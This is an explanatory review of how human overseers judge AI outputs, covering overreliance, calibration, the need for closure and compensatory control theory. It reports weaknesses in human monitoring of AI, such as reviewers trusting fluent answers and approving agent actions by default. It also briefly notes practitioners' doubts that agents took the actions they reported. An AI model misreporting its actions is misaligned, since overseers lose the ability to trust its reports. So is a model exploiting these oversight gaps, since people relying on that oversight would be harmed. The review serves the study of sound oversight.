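# How Human Overseers' Need for Structure and Confidence Shapes Their Evaluation of AI Outputs

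## Who oversees AI outputs, and what does judging them well mean?

A human *overseer* is anyone who checks an AI system's output and decides whether to accept, correct, reject or reward it. Companies that build AI systems hire some overseers, but most are people who have asked a chatbot a question and must decide what to make of the reply.

Many overseers cannot verify what they read, and they judge it partly by how confident and orderly it sounds. Psychologists have known for decades that people differ in how strongly they want order and definite answers. How much this desire distorts people's evaluation of AI outputs depends on who they are and what material they have in front of them.

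### Four overseers and what each can check

A paid rater compares two AI answers to the same question, such as two explanations of how a blood-pressure drug works, and marks the better one. Developers collect these choices as *preference data* and use them to train reward models, which predict what raters will like. The rater can tell from the text alone whether an answer addresses the question, contradicts itself or ignores an instruction, but checking the pharmacology takes expertise or a search for each claim. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged the factual correctness of single AI-written sentences because the researchers could collect reliable ground-truth labels more easily for a sentence than for a full response.

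A professional who reviews an AI suggestion usually knows more than the rater and is responsible for the result. For example, a software developer reviewing an AI system's proposed change to a company's billing code can read each line, run the tests and compare the outcome with the requirements. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and reading takes time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with AI coding tools. Of these, 51% said they had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code these tools generate. These are self-reports from volunteers, so they show where developers find review difficult, but not how many errors they miss.

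Ordinary users also judge AI outputs, for example when they ask a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit. They can read the answer, draw on some background knowledge and look elsewhere, but they can't see the probabilities the model computed to produce the answer. In a small pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86.4% of participants felt able to verify the solution to a simple problem and 59.1% the solution to a complex one. These figures are self-reported, and the shares who could actually verify the solutions may well be lower.

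The last kind of overseer approves an AI agent's actions. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as opening files, running commands and contacting other services. At some steps the program pauses and displays a request, and a person clicks yes or no. The person judges the action before it happens, so they can usually read the command but not see its effect. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

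Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle such requests. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve them by default. In the wider sample of 115, 62.6% had doubts about whether agents took the actions they reported.

Wu and colleagues found no clear link between how carefully developers reviewed AI-written code and how carefully they reviewed agent actions. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 64 (61%) also said that they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Long runs of prompts wear down attention, an effect known as approval fatigue, but this may not fully explain why developers approve actions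 without close review. Those who inspected *diffs*, the line-by-line displays of what has changed, did so less often for several risky kinds of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

### Relying too much and too little

*Overreliance* is accepting a wrong AI output that the overseer would have rejected after checking it or using their own judgement. *Underreliance* is the opposite error, rejecting a correct output. The same overseer can make both errors, so efforts to make people more sceptical may only replace overreliance with underreliance.

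*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers disagree about which accepted errors count as overreliance. One common method counts every wrong AI answer a person accepts, even if the person had already privately settled on the same answer. A newer method records the person's answer before showing the AI's and excludes such cases because the AI changed nothing. This isolates the AI's influence, but it requires a first answer, which chatbot users almost never write down. The definition above is closer to the newer method because it requires that the overseer would otherwise have rejected the output, though it also covers a user who could have looked something up and did not. The review also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or online crowd workers, so the evidence on professionals is thinner than the size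 of the literature suggests.

Three biases can produce these errors, and writers often run them together. Picture a physician whose software suggests pneumonia.

- *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and give too little weight to evidence against it. The physician goes along with pneumonia although a blood test points elsewhere.
- *Anchoring* is the pull of whatever figure or verdict comes first. Had the physician examined the scan before seeing the suggestion, they would have ended up further from it.
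- *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The physician suspected pneumonia from the start, takes the software's agreement as proof and stops looking.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists automation bias and anchoring among the obstacles to overseeing AI agents. Asking for the overseer's own view first works against anchoring, but it does little against confirmation bias when a physician's initial diagnosis is wrong and the software agrees with it. Confirmation bias can also lead to underreliance, since a physician convinced that the patient has heart failure may dismiss a correct suggestion of pneumonia.

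What an AI assistant shows raters also affects whether they rely on it too much. *Human-AI Complementarity* varied the assistant's help across ten experiments. Search results and snippets of evidence did not lead to overreliance, but adding the assistant's own verdict and a confidence score did.

*Trust* is an attitude, a willingness to depend on something when the outcome is uncertain, while *reliance* is a behaviour, what a person does with the output. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the two do not always match. Some people say they trust a system but never use it. In one cross-cultural study, still a preprint, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot establish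 that people overrely on AI. To establish that, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong and what people did with them.

### Calibration and discrimination

An overseer's confidence can have two separate faults, poor calibration and poor discrimination. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds with 70% confidence are true. *Discrimination* is how much more confidence the person gives to correct answers than to wrong ones.

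Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. An overseer reads all 100 answers and states, for each, how likely it is to be correct. Each of the 75 correct answers receives 90%, and each of the 25 wrong ones receives 80%. Average confidence is then

(75 × 90% + 25 × 80%) / 100 = 87.5%.

75% of the answers are correct, so the overseer's *calibration gap*, average confidence minus accuracy, is 12.5 points. Discrimination is 90 minus 80, or 10 points. The table shows how both numbers change if the overseer changes the ratings.

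| Ratings | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Average confidence | Calibration gap | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 80% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 10 points |
| All lowered by 12.5 points | 77.5% | 67.5% | 75% | 0 | 10 points |
| Same rating for everything | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answers doubted more | 100% | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 50 points |

Lowering every rating by the same amount closes the calibration gap but doesn't change discrimination. If this overseer accepts any answer that seems more likely right than wrong, all 25 errors get through both before and after the correction. Rating every answer 75% also closes the gap, but removes the little separation there was between right and wrong answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point about language models in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They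 note that a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help the reader decide which answers to doubt. In the bottom row, the overseer separates right from wrong answers five times as widely as at the start, but still overstates the system's accuracy by 12.5 points.

The calibration gap is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In the second row, every answer rated 77.5% is correct and every answer rated 67.5% is wrong, so the ratings are off at both levels even though average confidence equals overall accuracy. A stricter measure, *expected calibration error*, compares confidence with accuracy at each level and averages the sizes of the differences. By this measure, the original ratings are off by 27.5 points and the "corrected" ones by 33.75.

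Whether poor discrimination or poor calibration does more harm depends on the task. A rater picking the better of two answers needs discrimination, because uniform overconfidence would not change the choice. A user deciding whether to risk a month's rent on a chatbot's legal advice also needs calibration.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both in people judging AI answers. In their first experiment, 122 participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers measured discrimination with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the confidence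 values computed inside the models scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' internal confidence values therefore contained information about likely errors that readers did not get from the explanations.

Two of the study's measures differ from those in the worked example. Its "calibration gap" is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's own, rather than confidence minus accuracy. Its other measure, AUC, depends only on the order of the ratings, so the overseer who gave correct answers 90% and wrong ones 80% would score a perfect 1.0. Real ratings of correct and wrong answers overlap far more. The study also used models that are now old. The researchers chose questions to span the models' whole range of confidence, so the sample contained more errors than a typical one. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, so the result describes people who, like many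 chatbot users, have little to go on except the explanation.

When discrimination is weak, filtering out most errors also removes many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that errs 25% of the time, like the system in the worked example. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers meant withholding 52% of its correct ones. An overseer who rejects whatever feels doubtful faces the same tradeoff, and would presumably lose even more correct answers at an AUC near 0.6.

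### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people who oversee them to understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and "remain aware" of this bias. The article requires providers to make that awareness possible, but it does not require overseers to be unbiased. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe the resulting division of responsibility between providers and the organisations that deploy the systems as asymmetric. The article requires a second check only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions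 for policing and border control.

These duties have not begun. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) records an earlier Annex III date of 2 August 2026, which amendments this year postponed. Even after the duties begin, paid raters will mostly fall outside Article 14, since it concerns oversight of systems in use, and so will people who ask a chatbot everyday questions.

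Even an overseer who understands automation bias may have to decide without any means of checking the answer. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy cited in *Beyond accuracy* (2026), argues that policies requiring human oversight often assume reviewers have abilities that nobody has shown they have.

### When the content cannot be checked

In that position, people fall back on visible features such as fluency, a confident tone, tidy organisation and citations. Mitchell and colleagues point to studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

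Trusting a fluent, confident answer is often sensible when it comes from a person. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has argued that humans are hard to fool, and *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) accepts this for human speakers, who stake their reputation on what they assert and damage it when their confidence is misplaced. A language model has no reputation to lose in the conversation, and its developers train it towards the kind of answer readers prefer, so it can sound confident without the risk that makes a person's confidence informative. This argument is theoretical and does not establish how often people are misled, but the cues do fail in the way it predicts. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) observes that correct and fabricated answers can share the same fluency, confidence and coherence. The rater who cannot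 check the pharmacology judges the two explanations by how they read, and the wrong one may read better.

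## What are the needs for structure and closure, and do they predict trust in AI?

The *need for cognitive closure* is the desire for a definite answer and discomfort with leaving a question open. Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and neither can check the reply themselves. Psychologists would say that the one who accepts the answer, relieved to have the matter settled, has a higher need for closure than the one who leaves the question open until she has talked to a housing adviser. A related trait, *personal need for structure*, is a stable preference for order, routine and clear categories.

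The needs for structure and closure seem likely to help explain who trusts a confident, orderly AI answer, but few researchers have tested this directly. The limited evidence suggests that the need for closure has more to do with how well people tell good answers from bad ones than with how much they trust AI overall.

### Seizing and freezing

*Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) describes the need for closure both as a stable difference between people and as a state that a situation can bring on. The paper traces the effects of this need to two tendencies. Urgency is the wish to reach an answer as soon as possible, which leads people to "seize" on whatever information comes first. Permanence is the wish to keep that answer, which leads them to "freeze" on it and discount later information.

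A manager might read a reference that calls a candidate intelligent and hard-working, then stubborn and envious. If she has a high need for closure, she might form a good impression from the first words and interpret the rest to fit it, taking "stubborn" to mean "determined". Psychologists call this influence of early information a *primacy effect*. *Trusting others* (Acar-Burkay, Fennis and Warlop, 2014) reports, from a review of earlier studies, that people with a high need for closure show stronger primacy effects, rely more on stereotypes, and are less sensitive to alternatives to the hypothesis they are considering.

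People with a high need for closure want a clear answer, but they don't necessarily care which one. The handbook chapter *Motivated thinking* distinguishes this motive from the wish to reach a particular conclusion, such as that one is intelligent or that a friend is kind. The need for closure also differs from confirmation bias, which starts from an existing belief. But once someone has settled on an answer and resists changing it, the two can look the same to an observer.

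Deadlines, noise and mental fatigue raise the need for closure by making further thinking harder, while accountability and fear of error lower it by making a wrong answer more serious. In experiments that Kruglanski and Freund published in 1983, time pressure strengthened primacy effects and stereotyping, while fear of being wrong weakened them. In a study published the same year, Philip Tetlock asked students to judge a defendant's guilt from trial evidence. The order of the evidence did not sway students who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict, but it did sway those who learned this only after reading. If the same holds for AI oversight, telling reviewers about an audit after they have read the output will do little to reduce the influence of what they read first.

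### The scales and what they measure

*Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (Webster and Kruglanski, 1994) introduced a questionnaire covering five aspects of the need for closure: desire for predictability, preference for order and structure, discomfort with ambiguity, decisiveness and closed-mindedness. A later version has 41 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and a short form has 15. Among 38 graduate students, Acar-Burkay and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between scores on the two versions, so the short form loses little information.

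In work published in 1993, Steven Neuberg and Jason Newsom measured personal need for structure using statements about liking an orderly life and being distressed when order breaks down. They found that high scorers sorted information into simpler categories and were more likely to stereotype. Their scale measures the wish for structure as a lasting trait, although feeling a loss of control may also cause it.

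The two scales overlap. In 1997 Neuberg and colleagues argued that the closure scale measures more than one thing, because its decisiveness items have little to do with the others. They also argued that those other items largely repeat what the structure scale measures. Kruglanski and colleagues published a rebuttal the same year. Arne Roets and Alain Van Hiel later rewrote the decisiveness items because the original ones captured how easily people make decisions more than how much they want to. Studies that use the closure scale may therefore be partly measuring the need for structure.

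Two other traits are easy to confuse with these. *Need for cognition* is the enjoyment of effortful thinking. *Intolerance of uncertainty*, a concept from research on worry and anxiety, is a tendency to find uncertainty threatening or distressing. The statements in the table are paraphrases, and the last column is inferred from the definitions.

| Trait | Typical statement | Likely reaction to an AI answer that says "it depends" |
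|---|---|---|
| High need for closure | I'd sooner decide quickly than sleep on it | Looks for the nearest definite answer |
| High personal need for structure | I like my days to follow a clear routine | Wants the possibilities sorted into clear cases |
| Low need for cognition | I'd pick a simple problem over a complex one | Skips the reasoning |
| High intolerance of uncertainty | Not knowing what will happen stops me from acting | Worries, seeks reassurance or puts off deciding |

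Need for closure is distinct from need for cognition and intolerance of uncertainty. A chess player who loves hard problems but hates leaving one unsolved would be high in both need for cognition and need for closure. Someone who dislikes mental effort may be happy to leave a question unanswered, and so be low in both. A strong need for closure pushes people towards a decision, while intolerance of uncertainty can keep them from making one.

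### What the theory predicts for AI answers

Suppose the chatbot's reply about the deposit begins "Yes, the landlord may keep it", gives two paragraphs of reasons, and mentions near the end that the rule changes if nobody inspected the flat. A user with a high need for closure would probably make up their mind at "Yes", give the exception little weight, and be less likely to look up the law. They would probably also prefer this reply to one saying that the answer depends on the contract. A paid rater with the same disposition might settle on the first of two answers before giving the second a fair reading.

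People with a high need for closure will not necessarily trust AI more. If the user already believes that the landlord must return the deposit, freezing should lead them to dismiss the chatbot, even when it is right. In a 1993 study of persuasion between people, Kruglanski, Webster and Klem found that a heightened need for closure made participants easier to persuade when they had no prior information about a case and harder to persuade when they did. For AI, the theory predicts that a high need for closure increases overreliance among people without an opinion and underreliance among people who have one.

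If overseers answer before seeing the AI's output, those with a high need for closure may freeze on their own answer and stop checking once the AI agrees. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people check an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, but that evidence is not about need for closure.

### Do people with a high need for closure prefer a definite answer?

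*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the only experiment that measures need for closure in people judging chatbot answers. The researchers recruited 599 US adults and measured need for closure with six statements on a five-point scale. One statement is about enjoying a consistent routine, so the measure also captures some need for structure. No comparable study seems to have used Neuberg and Newsom's need for structure scale.

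Each participant read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced in October 2025. Some answers were correct, and others were false answers the researchers had prompted the models to write. Participants also saw zero, two or four refusals, depending on their group. In a refusal, the system replied that it could not answer, and in some groups it added that it had found too little information or conflicting information.

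Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones. The theory predicts a stronger preference for an answer over a refusal in people with a high need for closure, but the preference wasn't stronger in them. The difference in satisfaction was 1.96 points among people one standard deviation below average in need for closure and 1.93 among those one standard deviation above.

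The result counts against the prediction, but not decisively. Refusals without an explanation scored about 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1, so people with a high need for closure could hardly have rated them lower. Nahar and colleagues also did not test hedged answers, such as "probably yes, unless nobody inspected the flat", which differ from refusals because they may give people some of the closure they want.

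Need for closure did make a difference when participants rated the system as a whole. On a five-point scale, those with a high need for closure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did, a difference of a little over 0.4 standard deviations. Ratings did not differ reliably among people with an average or low need for closure. In an exploratory analysis, people with a high need for closure also viewed refusals more negatively when they were frequent and less negatively when they came with an explanation.

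### Do they tell good advice from bad?

Nahar and colleagues also measured how well participants could tell correct answers from false ones by asking how accurate each answer seemed. Participants with a low need for closure rated correct answers 0.93 points higher than false ones. The difference was 0.82 points for those with an average need for closure and 0.72 for those with a high need, about 23% smaller than in the low group.

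The effect is small. The reported test statistic implies that the need for closure accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in that difference that other factors in the analysis don't explain. The researchers measured the need for closure rather than inducing it, so something that tends to accompany it, such as less knowledge of the topics, could explain the effect. Still, the pattern fits the theory, because a person who reaches a verdict early has less chance to notice what is wrong with a false answer.

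These ratings don't show what participants would have done with the answers. The closest behavioural evidence comes from an experiment without AI. Yang and Li (2022), in *Influence of Need for Cognitive Closure and Advice Quality on Advice-Taking*, asked 145 Chinese university students who had never traded stocks to predict the prices of 30 stocks. After each prediction, the students saw an adviser's figure and could revise their own. The adviser was right 80% of the time for some students and 60% of the time for others.

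Yang and Li measured how far each student moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

A student who first predicts 5.00 yuan, sees advice of 6.00 and settles on 5.50 has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the student ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

All the students had 15 seconds, but the researchers showed half of them a countdown to raise their need for closure. Students without the countdown followed the better adviser more than the worse one. Those with the countdown followed both about equally, and they took more of the worse adviser's advice than the other students did.

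This finding is fragile, though it resembles the failure that worries people about AI oversight. It appeared only when Yang and Li used a logarithmic version of their measure. On the standard measure, the effect of advice quality did not depend on closure (p = 0.58). Even on the logarithmic version, the interaction explained about 0.2% of the variance. The analysis also treated some 4,350 predictions from only 145 people as independent, which makes chance patterns look more reliable than they are. Yang and Li also did not measure whether the countdown raised the need for closure. They took the interaction itself as evidence that it had, which is circular, since the countdown might simply have distracted people.

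Students in both groups rated the better adviser as more accurate (6.58 versus 5.67 on average), and the countdown did not reliably change these ratings. If the behavioural result is real, students with the countdown knew which kind of adviser they had but did not act on it, which a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown.

Similarly, Acar-Burkay and colleagues found in six studies that a higher need for closure made people's trust in each other more extreme. Participants with a high need for closure trusted close friends more than anonymous strangers, while closeness made little difference to how much those with a low need trusted someone. This held whether participants scored high on the scale or the researchers had temporarily raised their need for closure. After learning how trustworthy the other person had been, participants with a low need for closure adjusted their trust, but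 those with a high need did not.

It is hard to say what this implies for chatbots, because the predictions for an unfamiliar chatbot and for one that somebody has used every day for a year may be opposite, and an average across all users could hide both effects. The failure to update is more worrying for oversight. An overseer who formed a good opinion of a system last year might keep that opinion after the system starts making mistakes, but nobody seems to have tested this with AI.

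### Do they look less closely?

The prediction that people with a high need for closure search less remains untested for AI. The nearest evidence comes from *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which studied three ways people cope with the stress of making decisions. *Vigilance* means gathering information thoroughly before deciding, *hypervigilance* means deciding hurriedly and anxiously, and *buck-passing* means leaving decisions to others.

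Between August 2023 and April 2024, 810 volunteers from 69 countries judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. One myth was that pregnant women should eat for two. For each statement, participants could answer straight away or click to see ChatGPT's verdict, then click again to read its explanation. ChatGPT had produced the verdicts and explanations in July 2023. The researchers arranged for four of the ten verdicts to be wrong and warned participants that the AI might make mistakes.

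People who scored high on buck-passing looked at the AI's verdict for 33% of the statements, compared with 25% for those who scored low. This link weakened and was no longer statistically significant once Mei and colleagues accounted for age, education, nutrition knowledge and opinion of AI (p = 0.06). Each extra point on the 12-point buck-passing scale also went with 0.40 seconds less spent on the explanations people opened, while each extra point of vigilance went with 0.53 seconds more. For a typical difference between people (one standard deviation), both effects come to about 1.2 seconds, against an average reading time of 14 seconds.

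Hypervigilance is the closest match to seizing, and it predicted none of these behaviours. This is mild evidence against the idea that hurried, anxious deciders rely on AI, but hypervigilance and buck-passing scores were strongly correlated (0.59), so their effects are hard to separate. Neither score measures the need for closure, which is a desire to have a question answered. Someone with that desire may be glad to answer the question alone, unlike a buck-passer, who wants someone else to decide.

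Buck-passers also reported relying on ChatGPT more. Each extra point on the buck-passing scale was associated with 9% higher odds of reporting greater reliance. But these self-ratings don't show whether participants accepted ChatGPT's errors. When ChatGPT was wrong, participants judged 23% of statements correctly if they had looked at its verdict and 57% if they had not. Part of that difference may arise because people looked when they were already unsure. Among those who saw a wrong verdict, buck-passers did somewhat worse than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore links buck-passing to asking for AI advice and reading it quickly, but does not establish that buck-passers overrely on it.

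Researchers have studied need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, in AI users more often than need for closure. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people with a higher need for cognition made better use of information from an AI. They also gained more from *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept an AI's advice, for instance by having them give their own answer first. More recent studies also measure the trait, including Cau (2025), with 288 participants, and *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), with 455. These results aren't evidence about need for closure, because a person may enjoy thinking and still want a firm answer.

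We should perhaps expect only small effects from any of these questionnaires. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* distinguishes traits, which describe how a person tends to think in general, from the scrutiny a person gives a particular claim from a particular source. Someone who usually leaves decisions to others may still check a claim about a subject they know well. In Mei and colleagues' data, self-rated knowledge of the subject predicted behaviour better than buck-passing did. People who rated their nutrition knowledge as average had about 80% higher odds of looking at ChatGPT's verdict than people who rated it above average. A one-standard-deviation difference in buck-passing corresponded to about 16% higher odds.

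## Does feeling powerless change how people judge AI answers?

Nobody seems to have tested whether feeling powerless changes how people judge AI answers. It could, since a person's wish for a firm answer may depend on their circumstances as well as their personality. A well-known psychological theory predicts that people who feel powerless look harder for order, which could make a confident, tidy AI answer more attractive to them. However, the experiments behind the theory have replicated poorly.

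"Powerless" also has several meanings. If the tenant who asks a chatbot about her deposit has just lost her job and feels she has little control over her life, she has *low felt control*. If her landlord can evict her while she can do little to him, she has *low power* relative to him. If she can't follow the legal wording of her lease and knows nobody who can, she is *unable to check* the chatbot's answer.

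These conditions often occur together, but they don't have to. A powerful hospital director may be unable to check a chatbot's claim about tax law, and a developer who can test every line of AI-written code may feel she has little control over the rest of her life. The conditions also call for different remedies. The tenant who can't check needs a housing adviser or a plain summary of the law. A junior employee with low power may already have spotted the AI's error and need only permission to say so. If low felt control distorts judgement by itself, neither remedy would fully correct the distortion.

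### Compensatory control theory

According to *compensatory control theory*, which the psychologist Aaron Kay and colleagues set out in 2008, people need to see the world as orderly rather than random. Feeling in control of their own lives helps meet that need, and when that feeling weakens, they look for order elsewhere. In-Mind's *Sense-making through science* compares perceived order to a full glass. Personal control and control by outside forces both help fill it, so more of one can make up for less of the other.

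*Compensatory Control* (Kay, Whitson and colleagues, 2009) describes three ways people find this order. They may see patterns in noise or take up superstitions and conspiracy theories, defend the political institutions that offer control, or believe in a God who intervenes in events. *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* (Landau, Kay and Whitson, 2015) also includes a general preference for what is simple and clear, even in matters unrelated to the original loss of control. This preference is the part of the theory most relevant to AI answers.

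The experiments closest to an overseer's situation concern ambiguity at work. Ma and Kay (2017) found that people with reduced control judged ambiguous situations more negatively, such as when a supervisor assigns several tasks without saying which to do first, according to *Who needs control?* (Gibbs, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a review that Kay co-wrote. A stronger need for structure partly explained the effect. People with reduced control might also be more negative about a chatbot answer that begins "it depends".

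The theory allows more than one outcome for the tenant, though. She might defer to the chatbot as an outside authority, or she might favour whichever answer is tidiest, whoever wrote it. She might also reject the advice and decide for herself, because Landau, Kay and Whitson also count strengthening one's own agency as a way people restore control. Unless researchers say beforehand which of these they expect, they could make almost any result fit the theory.

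### Seeing images in noise

*Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) provides the best-known evidence that low control makes people look for order. It reports six experiments with 25 to 50 people each, which lowered participants' sense of control in three ways. In the first two experiments, participants tried to work out the concept behind a series of items. One group got random feedback on their answers, while the comparison group got none. In three others, participants wrote about a time when they had lacked control. In the remaining one, they read that the stock market was either volatile or stable.

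Whitson and Galinsky measured illusory patterns by showing participants grainy pictures and asking whether each contained an image. In the second experiment, half of the 24 pictures contained a faint object. The researchers had used software to remove the object from the rest, so any image participants saw in those was imaginary. A later experiment used random black dots instead, in case the software had left traces of the objects.

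| Method of lowering control | Outcome | Low control | Comparison | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random feedback | Score on the personal need for structure scale | 44.9 | 38.2 | 0.045 |
| Random feedback | Images seen in 12 pictures without one | 5.16 | 3.47 | 0.09 |
| Memory of lacking control | Belief that a superstitious act affected an outcome | 4.92 | 3.50 | 0.05 |
| Memory of a threat without control | Images seen in 10 pictures of random dots | 2.92 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
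| News of a volatile market | Negative statements remembered about a company (there were 4) | 5.0 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| Memory of lacking control | Images seen in pictures without one | 5.44 | 3.24 and 3.47 | 0.03 |

In the last experiment, one group recalled lacking control and then answered questions about a value they cared little about. They saw more imaginary images than either of two comparison groups. The first comparison group skipped the memory task. The second did it and then completed a questionnaire about a value that mattered to them, an exercise called self-affirmation that reduces many kinds of distress. Whitson and Galinsky took the result as a sign that discomfort drives the search for patterns.

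The fourth experiment ruled out a simpler explanation, that any unpleasant memory makes people see things that aren't there. All participants recalled a threatening event, and only their control over it differed. Independent raters found no difference in how threatening the two sets of memories were.

The stock-market experiment is harder to interpret. Both companies had two positive statements for every negative one, but participants read twice as many statements about one company as about the other. In a volatile market, only 25% chose the company they knew less about, compared with 58% in a stable market. Whitson and Galinsky attribute this to participants falsely remembering extra bad news about that company. But describing the market as volatile made it seem less predictable without taking away anything participants controlled. Preferring the better-documented company in a volatile market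 may also just be prudent.

Overseeing AI also differs from looking at static, because the worry is that overseers will be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The picture task could have measured a similar ability, but participants found almost all the real images (11.4 out of 12 on average). Whitson and Galinsky therefore couldn't tell whether low control makes people worse at separating real patterns from false ones or just more likely to report a pattern.

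### The replications

Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the tendency to detect living agents where there are none. Lowering participants' sense of control had no overall effect on any of them. A non-significant result can simply mean that an experiment was too small, so they used Bayesian statistics to measure support for the absence of an effect, and the data favoured no effect. *Rationality and perception* reports another failure, in which participants with lowered control became more reluctant to report a pattern and did worse on the task.

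Van Elk and Lodder also reanalysed the evidence for the theory. Landau, Kay and Whitson had combined 55 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between lowered control and the search for structure. They found no sign of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones, but the reanalysis found strong signs of it. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019) explain in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* that the original analysis had overstated the studies' margins of error, possibly because of a coding mistake, and this hid the bias. The corrected correlation is about 0.19.

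Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged that their samples were small but argued that the consistency of their results made up for it. The meta-analysis makes that consistency look less reassuring. Even if the true correlation were 0.24, an experiment with 29 people would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. Six experiments of roughly that size should have produced several clear failures, yet the weakest result in the table has a p-value of 0.09. We would expect this pattern when failures tend to go unpublished, though it doesn't show what happened in any one laboratory.

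Hoogeveen and colleagues then repeated the theory's founding experiment, in which Kay and colleagues had found that recalling a lack of control strengthened belief in a controlling God. The original had about nine people per group, while the replication had 829 in total across the Netherlands and the United States. Kay co-authored the replication, and reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. Participants described a recent pleasant event over which they had either total control or none, then rated how much God or another non-human entity controls what happens in the universe.

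Belief did not rise in either country. The data were more likely if the memory task had no effect than if it strengthened belief, by a factor of 5.4 in the Netherlands and 11.2 in the United States.

Recalling an uncontrollable event also failed to lower people's general sense of control over their lives, even though participants followed the instructions. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the uncontrollable events at between 2.3 and 2.9, and over the controllable ones at between 5.6 and 5.9. One participant recalled a neighbour quietly paying for dinner, which is unlikely to weaken anyone's belief in an orderly world.

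The theory could still be right despite this failure. If the task never lowered people's sense of control, the experiment didn't test what happens when control is low. The original researchers had also suggested that a check might miss the drop, because people who have restored their sense of order by affirming God's control may no longer report lacking control. Hoogeveen and colleagues reply that belief in God did not rise, so nothing had restored the sense of control and the check should still have shown a drop.

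Another possible explanation for the failed replication is that its events were pleasant. *Lacking Control* reports two experiments in which people who lacked control in bad circumstances saw more illusory patterns, while those who lacked it in good circumstances saw fewer. But the original experiment on beliefs about God also used pleasant events, so this can't explain why only that experiment found an effect, though it can cast doubt on the original result.

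After both sets of replications, Gibbs and colleagues restated the theory and argued that culture affects who finds a loss of control threatening. They expect the threat to be greater for people who see themselves as independent individuals, an outlook they associate with the United States and Western Europe. That may explain variation elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why the experiment on God failed in two countries where the effect should have been strong.

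The evidence for differences between people is stronger. American participants who generally felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God, though Dutch participants did not. Van Elk and Lodder found links between general feelings of control and such beliefs in four of their seven experiments. But a correlation doesn't show which came first. People who think God directs events may conclude that they have less control themselves. Similarly, if a survey linked low felt control to trust in AI, the reason could be that people who feel helpless turn to chatbots, or that handing decisions to chatbots makes people feel helpless.

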